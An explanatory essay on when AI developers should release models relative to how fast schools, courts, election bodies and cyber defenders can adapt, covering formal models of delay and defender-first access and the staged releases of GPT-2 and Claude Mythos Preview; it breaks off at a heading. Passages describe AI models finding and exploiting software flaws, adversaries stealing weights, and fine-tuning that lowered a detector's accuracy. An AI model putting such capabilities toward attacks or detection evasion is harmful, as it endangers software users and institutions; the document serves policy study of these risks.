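# Timing AI Releases to Institutions' Capacity to Adapt

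## What release timing means and why it might matter

A release is the moment when an AI developer first lets people outside the company use a new model or feature, whether that means a few selected users or everyone. The schools, courts and election authorities that then have to deal with the model follow their own institutional calendars of fixed dates, such as exam weeks, terms and polling days. Does the amount of harm a release does depend on when it falls in those calendars, or on how quickly releases follow one another? If so, should developers plan around it?

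Suppose a developer plans to release an app that writes out full solutions to photographed maths problems, and a university course has a take-home exam in March. If the app comes out a week before the exam, students have time to find it, but lecturers don't have time to write a different paper. If it comes out a week after, students can't use it on that exam, and the university has a year to move the next one into a supervised hall. The two-week delay makes a large difference to the exam grades but much less to the course's weekly homework, which students hand in all year, because a later release mostly just delays the copying.

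The exam is a dated event, which the app can harm only around a fixed date, while homework is a standing process, which it can harm at any time. The filing of lawsuits is also a standing process. An election is mostly a dated event, but the campaign runs for months before polling day, and a false story can do damage at any point in it.

How fast the institution can change also matters. Its adaptation cycle is the time it needs to notice a change, decide on a response and put it into practice. For the maths course, that means noticing that the homework has become suspiciously good, getting a committee to agree on a new form of assessment, and rewriting the course.

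### Date, notice and interval

The timing of a release can mean its date, the notice the developer gives beforehand, or the interval between releases. These can vary independently, and an institution can benefit from one without benefiting from the others.

Delaying a release helps with a scheduled event if the new date falls after the event. Developers do delay releases, but so far mostly for their own reasons. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic put off the public release of its latest model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted the time to build stronger safeguards against misuse and unauthorised hacking, and might extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Two months earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, also over safety concerns,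 according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A six-week delay from the end of November avoids the December exams at many universities, but Amodei's stated reasons were unrelated to exams.

Advance notice can shorten the time that homework is unprotected, which a later release date alone does not. Suppose the university needs eight months to change its homework and starts only when the app appears. Leaving holidays aside, the homework is unprotected for eight months, whether the app came out on the first of March or the fifteenth. If the developer gives three months' warning and the university acts on it, this period falls to five months. In general, with an adaptation cycle of length A and usable notice of length N, the period lasts A − N, or zero if N is larger. An announcement that a more capable model is coming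 gives a lecturer almost no usable notice, whereas a chance to run last year's problem sets through the model would give a good deal.

The interval between releases affects whether an institution's response still works by the time it is ready. If the university takes eight months to respond to a model and a new one comes out every three months, two more models will be out before it finishes. A supervised exam on paper will still work however good the app becomes, but software that detects machine-written answers may fail against the next version. Short intervals therefore do the most harm when an institution's response depends on the details of a particular model.

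This problem is severe in law-making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI capabilities, which improve significantly from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. As an example of rules becoming outdated, it cites some current rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computation when it answers, so the threshold may be a poor guide to what the model can do. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), a formal study of the mismatch, similarly separates an institution's delay in starting from the duration of its rollout.

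The interval between releases can depend on meeting a condition instead of waiting a set number of months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. Under such a scheme, the gap between capability levels would last as long as the safeguards took. Schools and courts might still not be ready by then.

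### Adaptation as a way of reducing harm

All of this assumes that institutions can do something useful with time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what they might do. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability, with diffusion meaning how widely the capability is available and to whom. The definition deliberately holds the technology fixed. The paper compares this to climate policy, where cutting emissions and adjusting society to the warming that happens anyway are separate tasks.

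Their framework has five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm results, and wider impacts follow. In an election, the use might be a fake recording of a candidate. The initial harm is that voters believe it, and the wider impact is an election result that differs from what voters wanted, or a loss of public trust in the count.

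Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three links. Society can avoid the harmful use, for instance by making election interference a crime so that fewer people attempt it. It can defend against a use that happens anyway, for instance through public awareness campaigns that teach voters to doubt surprising recordings, so that fewer are fooled. It can also remedy a harm that has already occurred. In extreme cases, with robust evidence of manipulation, a government can rerun the election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, though Bernardi and colleagues urge caution about doing so.

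These measures need different amounts of warning before an election. A new criminal law needs the most, because it has to pass through a legislature and become known before the campaign begins. An awareness campaign needs less, but it is useless after polling day. A rerun needs no warning about the AI model, since the authorities order it after the vote, but it is by far the most disruptive of the three. An election authority surprised by a late release therefore loses the less disruptive options first.

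Bernardi and colleagues class staged release, in which a developer makes a model available in steps with time between them, as an intervention on diffusion rather than as adaptation. They still recommend it because it gives society more time to implement adaptations. Postponing a release until after an event with a fixed date can protect that event without further effort from anyone, but delay helps an ongoing process only to the extent that somebody carries out adaptations during it.

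Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a loop of identifying and assessing risks, identifying and assessing possible responses, then implementing the responses and measuring whether they work. An adaptation cycle is the time one pass takes. The loop can start before a capability has spread. In their example, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI tools that find software vulnerabilities to become widely available, and invested in hardening infrastructure in advance. The loop can also be very slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They add that some damage may be permanent if a harm goes unchecked even for a while, in which case a late response does not make up for the delay.

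The framework classifies interventions but does not measure their effectiveness. Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of the examples they list, so the framework cannot be used to determine how much harm a month of preparation prevents.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, has made the best-known argument for treating delay as preparation time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she shares the fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for hacking or biological weapons, but disagrees with those who conclude that governments must keep models capable of this out of general circulation indefinitely.

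The argument starts from costs. Building the world's best model gets more expensive every year, so a government that wants to monitor the frontier can watch a handful of very large projects. But a government worried about one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, faces the opposite trend, because an ability gets steadily cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

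There is good evidence that costs fall this way. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and note that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. For more recent models, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on standard AI tests has fallen about thirteenfold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye's figures are for the price of running a model, so they support Toner's point only indirectly. A model can be very cheap to use and still be available only through a company's interface, where the company can refuse requests and ban users.

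Falling costs make an AI capability harder to restrict. Toner imagines that nuclear weapons needed less uranium and less enrichment each year. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up on farms, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Rules meant to contain a fixed AI capability permanently would likewise become more intrusive and less effective, so restriction can only hold it back for a while.

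That limited period is the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping new models private for some months or years, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability before it arrives so that preparation can start earlier. Neither helps unless people use the time to prepare. Toner suggests measures such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, but adds that a specialist would draw up a better list. A defender-first window, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, applies the same idea by giving the people who must protect systems access to the model before others.

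In an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Helen Toner explained why defenders need the head start even if AI eventually favours them. A teenager in a basement can start using a new model almost at once, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to work through very old code under complicated rules about what they may update and when. On this view, the danger may last only through a transition period.

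One way to measure the buffer is by how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, trail the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that leading open-weight models from the first half of 2026 performed like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result covers only hacking and does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for a later open model. The gap may be shorter on a more general comparison. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open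 model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Seven months is less than a school year, and a small fraction of the time a major law takes. Toner anticipated that if AI advances very quickly, the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard to make, and several new threats may arrive at once along with economic and political upheaval. In that case, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." A new technique might also make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. And a delay affects only people who have no other way to get the capability, a condition that *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds into a formal model.

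The argument also needs some adjustment before it fits schools and courts. Toner has in mind attackers, whom a company would try to keep off its service and who may have to wait for a model they can run themselves. A student who wants an essay written can use the ordinary hosted product the day it opens. For homework or court filings, then, the buffer is the time the developer leaves between showing a capability and opening it to the public, and there is no buffer if both happen at the same time. The developer has more control here than in Toner's cases, at least until a competitor offers a close substitute.

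### What could count as evidence

No one has randomly assigned the release date of a frontier model, so the existing evidence on release timing is less direct than an experiment would provide. A clean test would give the same model to comparable schools or courts on different, randomly chosen dates and compare the harm. In practice, developers choose release dates for their own reasons, most institutions tend to get access at once, and rival models often come out around the same time.

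Formal models can show which quantities a delay depends on, but not their values. The history of staged releases records what developers and defenders did with the time they had, without showing what would have happened otherwise. Institutions' records, such as study logs, court filings and counts of reported election incidents, can reveal a change after a release, but a rise in filings over two years could have many causes besides one model's release date. Experiments that randomly assign who uses an AI tool, or who reads a message written by one, are much better at isolating cause and effect. However, they measure the effect of the tool, so claims about the effect of its release date need a separate argument.

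Companies have sometimes switched off features for a fixed period around an exam or an election. These cases are the closest thing to a test of timing itself, because the date determines when people have access. But the people affected already know the tool and will soon have it back, so their situation differs from that of people who first encounter it a week before the exam.

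## Mathematical models of how long to hold a release

The simplest way to calculate the harm from a release is to multiply use by vulnerability for each week and add up the results. Use is how much people do with the model, and vulnerability is how much damage each unit of use does to the institution. A later release postpones use, and preparation lowers vulnerability. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

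Suppose students in the university maths course learn 10 units less from their weekly homework in the app's first week, and the university adapts at a steady pace until the homework is safe 100 weeks later. The weekly loss falls in a straight line from 10 units to zero, so the total loss is half of 10 × 100, or 500 units.

If the developer holds the app back for eight weeks and the university does nothing in that time, the same decline starts eight weeks later and the total loss is still 500 units. If the university prepares at half its normal speed, it has done four weeks' worth of adapting by the release. The loss then starts at 9.6 units a week and lasts 96 weeks, for a total of about 461. At full speed, it starts at 9.2 and lasts 92 weeks, for a total of about 423. Each week's worth of adapting done before the release prevents nearly 10 units of loss, because it removes one of the early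 weeks, when losses are highest.

A delay that isn't used to prepare postpones losses without reducing them. One year after the original release date, the course would have lost 385 units without the delay and 343 with a delay but no preparation. An evaluator who stopped counting then would report a saving of 42 units, but the course would lose those units later. Someone who gives less weight to later losses could still count the postponement as a small gain. Even at a steep discount rate of 35% a year, the losses would count for only about 5% less. But students who would have used the app honestly would also have to wait eight weeks for it.

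A delay can prevent a large loss at an exam even if the university doesn't use the time to prepare. Suppose the course has a take-home exam four weeks after the planned release and another a year later, and the loss at each would be 60 units if the university were completely unprepared. With the same steady adaptation, an on-time release leads to a loss of about 58 units at the first exam and 26 at the second. The eight-week delay moves the release past the first exam, so nothing is lost there. If the university doesn't prepare during the delay, the loss at the second exam rises from 26 units to 31, because the university starts adapting eight weeks later. The delay is still clearly worthwhile, since it reduces the total loss from about 84 units to 31.

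This arithmetic doesn't ensure that anyone prepares, though. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that in cyber defence, a head start is wasted unless somebody sorts the flaws the model finds and gets the fixes to the people who need them.

### Deadlines that make the defender act

Software security has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. After a researcher reports a flaw to a program's vendor, somebody has to decide when to tell everyone else. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this decision as the choice of a protected period before public disclosure. A social planner, representing a public-interest body such as the coordination centre CERT/CC, sets its length, and the vendor chooses when to release a patch.

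Without a protected period, attackers learn about a flaw while every user is still exposed. If the period is unlimited, the vendor tends to take longer to patch the flaw than its customers would like, because it pays for writing and testing the patch while they suffer much of the damage from an attack. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the flaw independently. The best deadline gives the vendor just enough time to finish the patch if it hurries. It has a reason to hurry because the public will learn that its product is unsafe if it misses the deadline.

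In practice, the software industry settled on disclosing flaws after 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) lists three conditions for this kind of deadline to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an attack. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, especially the third, because the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

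A developer that announces a firm release date sets a similar deadline for schools. An open-ended promise to hold the model until schools are ready gives them less reason to start preparing. But a software vendor that misses its deadline may lose customers, while a university that fails to change its homework by the release date may see little effect on its budget. If missing the date has no consequences for the institution, it learns when the model will arrive but is under little pressure to prepare.

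### Who a delay holds back

Commey's model of withholding concerns dual-use AI, which helps with both attack and defence. While the developer restricts its AI model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals look for a substitute with nearly the same capability. They might steal a model's weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign release. Defenders who didn't get early access also look for substitutes, often with less money and fewer illegal options.

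In Commey's baseline, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

Under restriction, adversaries have more access to a capability than defenders do exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey proves this by adding up the time each group has the capability, discounting later years. With substitution rate λ and discount rate ρ, the total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access under restriction and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, so in this example restriction reduces access for both, but more for defenders.

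A release adds little to a group's capability at a given date if the group would probably have found a substitute by then anyway. After one year of restriction at the baseline rates, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release adds more to defenders' expected capability at that date. Different rates can easily reverse this result. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability as to defenders'.

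A developer may still have reason to hold a model when adversaries are fast. Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a public model but wouldn't go to the trouble of finding a substitute, so a release gives them almost the full capability. Commey's mathematical model also includes a one-time penalty for open release, because copied weights can't be recalled.

In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey derives the rate at which adversaries must find a substitute for broad release to match controlled access. Let D be the advantage of controlled access if adversaries could never find a substitute, M the total discounted harm if they had the capability forever, and θ = D/M. The threshold rate is then ρθ / (1 − θ). If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so broad release is better whenever adversaries need less than about three years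 on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, they would need to find one in under four months on average. There is no threshold if D is larger than M, because controlled access is then better however quickly adversaries find a substitute, or if D is negative, because broad release is then better however slowly they find one.

### The chance that a window is long enough

A defender-first window succeeds in Commey's model if the defender puts its protection in place before two other events, an adversary finding a substitute and the public release. Suppose the defender finishes at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The chance density of the defender finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that no adversary has found a substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

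P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender would win a race against the adversary with no time limit. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes. A longer window increases only the second factor, so it cannot raise the defender's chance of winning above μ / (μ + λ).

With the baseline adversary rate of 0.95 a year, the formula gives these chances of success:

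| Average time the defender needs | Two-month window | One-year window | Window with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five months (Commey's baseline) | 32% | 70% | 72% |
| Six months | 26% | 64% | 68% |
| Three years | 5% | 19% | 26% |

For a defender who needs six months on average, lengthening the window from two months to a year is very valuable, but extending it further adds little. For a defender who needs three years on average, a one-year window fails about four times in five, mainly because the defender is so slow. Even if adversaries could never find a substitute, that window would succeed only 28% of the time.

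A quick defender does worse when adversaries get substitutes sooner. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, which suggests that about a year may be too long an estimate of the average wait for a substitute. If adversaries need six months instead, the six-month defender's chance in a one-year window drops from 64% to 49%. But Commey warns against inferring a substitution rate directly from such a lag. A comparable model may exist for some time before a particular group can run it, and a group with stolen weights doesn't have to wait for a public release.

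Commey wrote the model for cyber defence. When it is extended to schools and courts, the constant rate is probably the part that fits worst. It gives a defender some chance of finishing on the first day, but a university may be unable to change an assessment until a committee meets next term. If a defender always took exactly six months, a two-month window would never be long enough. A one-year window would succeed 62% of the time, close to the 64% in the table. The formula is therefore most misleading for short windows, where it overstates how well slow institutions are protected.

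Commey then compares a defender-first window with permanent controlled access and two kinds of immediate open release, one with default safeguards and one with few restrictions. With the baseline inputs, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years, and immediate open release with default safeguards is nearly as good. But the computation didn't allow windows longer than two years, and Commey says not to treat the 1.72 as a recommendation. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, open release with default safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open release with few restrictions in 6.8%.

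Those percentages aren't probabilities that each policy is right, because they depend heavily on which inputs the analyst tries. Controlled access ranks first 7.7% of the time when the inputs stay in a narrow range and 32.3% when they vary widely. The benefits of access and the chance of a serious failure under controlled access affect the ranking at least as much as the adversaries' speed. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer would need to measure than for choosing a date. Commey recommends tying a window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, since a number of months is little indication of whether anybody has deployed anything.

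### Why the gap in capability matters

Landolt and colleagues model in more detail how a head start changes the contest between attackers and defenders. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. The AI developer moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender has a new model before the attacker gets it. It can also release the model to both at once, or to neither. The attacker and defender then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks.

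Each week, a defender and an attacker can each attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, and can then use it every week against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The attacker can instead wait for the patch and work backwards from it. A better AI model raises the chance that a step succeeds.

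Giving both sides a better model may not help the defender, because it has more steps to complete. The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. The paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that an attacker needs nearly 12 weeks on average to build an exploit and a defender needs about 13 to ship a patch. If both sides move to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's more capable successor, the times fall to about 7 and 10 weeks, and the attacker's lead doubles to three weeks. If only the defender has Mythos, it needs about 10 weeks and the attacker still needs nearly 12.

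The full game shows the same pattern. As both sides move together from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos and the attacker stays one model behind, the attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare improves to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues therefore say that the gap in capability matters rather than the shared level. An embargo doesn't create this gap, because both sides keep the older model.

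The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week of delay. For the transition from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the developer's best window is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. To test the result, Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the capability estimates 150 times for each of four model transitions. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, with the highest share for the transition to Mythos.

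This result is weaker than it looks because the capability estimates came from a language model. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who read benchmark results and estimated how often each step would succeed in a week. The random draws used the disagreement among the five. Since all five were the same model, they probably shared many of its mistakes, and their disagreement may greatly understate the uncertainty. Landolt and colleagues didn't measure the cost of delay either, but chose a value at which an intermediate window is worthwhile. Early access remained the best option at every cost they tried for Mythos, but the length of the window changed.

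A more basic problem is that the model assumes the attacker can't get the new capability before the window closes. In reality, a competitor might release a similar AI system, or somebody might steal this one. At Commey's baseline rate, an adversary would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, and finding one would end the gap early. The model also assumes the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do.

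Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing disclosed more than twice as many flaws, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. This finding supports a head start for defenders, but not the specific figure of 24 weeks.

### Liability and the length of the window

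The defender in Landolt and colleagues' game works on patches whenever doing so reduces attacks, but a real company also has to decide how much to spend. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A regulator can give the bank a period of exclusive access to the AI model and decide how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

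The window gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability determines how hard it works during that time. Like the unprepared university, a bank that pays for none of the harm has little reason to use even a long window. One might therefore expect full liability to be best, since the bank would then treat all of the damage as its own loss.

Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when there is a window. Stronger liability makes the bank search harder, but the attacker expects this and hurries to strike before the bank repairs the flaws. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. This is mostly a problem once the attacker has access, because during the window the attacker can't respond by searching faster with the same model. Stronger liability therefore does more good when the window is longer. In Gans's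 main case, where the bank has few exposed flaws at the start, full liability is the best policy if the window is long enough.

But a long window delays everyone else who wants to use the model, which can favour a shorter window with only partial liability. When a regulator chooses liability and timing together, the best policy can be to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately. Withholding makes most sense when the harm from a breach is large and wider access is worth little. As the value of wider access rises, each month of delay loses more benefit, which favours staging and, at the extreme, immediate release. Staging is worth the wait only if the bank can remove enough flaws during the window.

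If better AI makes both sides more productive at searching, staged access is the best policy in a wider range of circumstances, but the window needn't be any longer, because a bank that searches faster can get more done in the same time. A developer with a very capable model might therefore have a stronger case for giving defenders access first, but no case for a long defender-first period.

Gans's results hold for a bank with little exposure at the start, whereas a university that sets unsupervised homework in every course is heavily exposed from the start. The general point about incentives probably applies to universities too. If a university suffers little when its students copy their homework, it may just respond to a longer window by starting to adapt later.

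### Whether schools and courts can be defenders

These security models assume that someone can identify the defender in advance and that the defender can prepare during the delay. In the AI versions, the defender prepares by using the AI model itself. A software company fits these assumptions well because it can run the AI model on its own code, fix the problems it finds, and send the same patch to every customer.

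A school fits less well than a software vendor. A lecturer with early access can run last year's exam through the model and see which questions it solves. But the slow part is usually getting a new assessment approved and finding rooms for a supervised exam, which early access doesn't speed up much. In Commey's terms, the university's rate μ stays low even after it gets the model. One university's redesigned course also can't protect thousands of others the way a software patch can. A national exam board is closer to a software vendor, because it writes one exam for many schools.

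Treating students as attackers is also misleading. In Landolt and colleagues' game, anything the attacker gains is a loss to the defender. But a student who uses a model to understand a proof gains something the university wants them to have. Keeping the model from students for longer would prevent some learning as well as some copying, so the best window could be shorter than a security model suggests, or there might be no good reason for one.

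A court is easy to identify, and its staff could use early access to see what AI-written filings look like or to test citation-checking software. However, the court has to deal with whatever people file, and a person who uses AI to bring a case without a lawyer may have a good claim. More filings mean more work for the court, but they aren't harmful in the way a successful hack is. Early access for clerks also wouldn't by itself add judges or change the court's rules.

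A model of limited capacity may suit both institutions better than a model of attack and defence. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) studies how quickly an economy should adopt AI when it can absorb only so much disruption at a time. Faster adoption brings the benefits sooner, but more people have to adjust at once. The paper compares the extra adjustment cost of instant adoption with its extra benefit, and derives a threshold for the gain from the technology. At least one slower speed is better than adopting the technology everywhere immediately if the gain is below this threshold, but not if it is above.

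The same reasoning applies to a university. Suppose, in another made-up example, that an app affects 24 courses and the university can redesign four a month. If the app covers all 24 from the start, four courses are exposed for one month, four for two months, and so on up to six, for a total of 84 course-months of exposure. If the developer instead opens the app to four courses' worth of subjects each month, and the university redesigns those courses that same month, the total is only 24. The benefit comes from spreading out the release, since nobody has early access and the university works no faster. However, students in the later subjects wait up to five months for the app.

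This assumes that the university knows what to redesign. If it can find out only by watching students use the app, holding the app back also postpones that discovery. Economists disagree about the implications. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. In their model, when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

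Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that this conclusion depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn only from real-world use, they learn nothing by delaying, and there is generally a case for faster adoption so that harms come to light and people can respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal *Economic Policy*, gives disruption to education as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real use.

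How much a school can learn before a release depends on the task. An exam board can find out in an afternoon whether a model solves its paper, but not whether students will stop attempting homework after six months with the app, or whether they will do worse in a supervised exam as a result. A trial in a few schools would provide some of this information while limiting the harm, but it would have to run long enough for students' habits to change. Eight weeks might be too short for that, even if it is long enough to rewrite an exam paper.

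## The record of staged releases from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Developers have staged releases since at least 2019. That history can be compared with the mathematics, but it consists of a few case reports with no comparison group.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the release. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so in February it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version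 in November.

OpenAI wanted to study each size of GPT-2 before releasing the next. It also hoped that, over the nine-month rollout, the public would become a little more skeptical of what they read.

Four research groups worked with OpenAI during the hold. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had trained further on specialised text.

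The Cornell researchers had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for both larger versions, which was statistically similar to the real article. A follow-up study without hand-picking also found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. By this measure, withholding the full model after August protected readers very little, because anyone could already download a version nearly as convincing.

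Detection research made more use of the delay. In May, OpenAI published samples of text from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that researchers could build detectors before anyone could download those models. An early, simple detector was 74% accurate on the full model's text under one common setting, compared with 50% for guessing. By November, OpenAI had a detector with about 95% accuracy, and it published the code.

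A 95% accurate detector is less useful to a school than it sounds. OpenAI measured that accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts, but most of the essays a school receives may be human-written. Suppose 50 essays out of 1,000 are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It will flag about 48 of the machine-written essays and about 48 of the human-written ones. People can also adapt a model to avoid detection. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its earlier detectors fell to 76%.

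OpenAI also monitored public forums for misuse. Its staff found some discussion of misuse, which they attributed to the press coverage in February, but it had declined by mid-May. They found no large-scale misuse and only a few explicit plans. But Solaiman and colleagues warn that state agencies and other skilled groups are much harder to observe.

Others built similar models before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy, but decided against it after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could build one. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

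Low misuse of GPT-2 could mean that holding back the larger versions worked, or that the model wasn't much use to propagandists. The second explanation seems more likely, because people had the smaller versions for months and did little visible harm with them.

 

Low misuse is therefore weak evidence that the hold worked. Its clearer benefit was knowledge, including the credibility results and the detector. All four partners were research groups, with no school, court or election authority among them. Solaiman and colleagues did suggest that platforms, including those in education, might need to track details such as how long a text took to write. A university that acted on this in November 2019 would have had three years to prepare before ChatGPT's public release.

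### Waiting lists and hosted access

OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, as a hosted service and didn't release the weights. The service opened in June 2020 with a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021. Its image generator DALL-E 2 had a waiting list from April to September 2022. A developer that hosts a model controls access to it, so the developer can correct a mistake at one stage before moving to the next. OpenAI later used this control to keep its video generator Sora closed until after the 2024 US election.

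A hosted stage can also end without the developer's consent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The same paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years, so the leak left little time for such research.

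### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to reach this level soon, so it wanted the people who maintain important software to repair the flaws first.

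Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch on 7 April. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so their head start began before 7 April.

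On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, but Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

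Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the launch partners were already among the most capable defenders, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to use such a model even if they have access. These organisations mostly have to wait for others to repair the products they use. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber more broadly, giving vetted defenders access in tiers. But Ee and Kraprayoon think neither company had a concrete plan for helping the organisations that most needed it.

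### Finding flaws and repairing them

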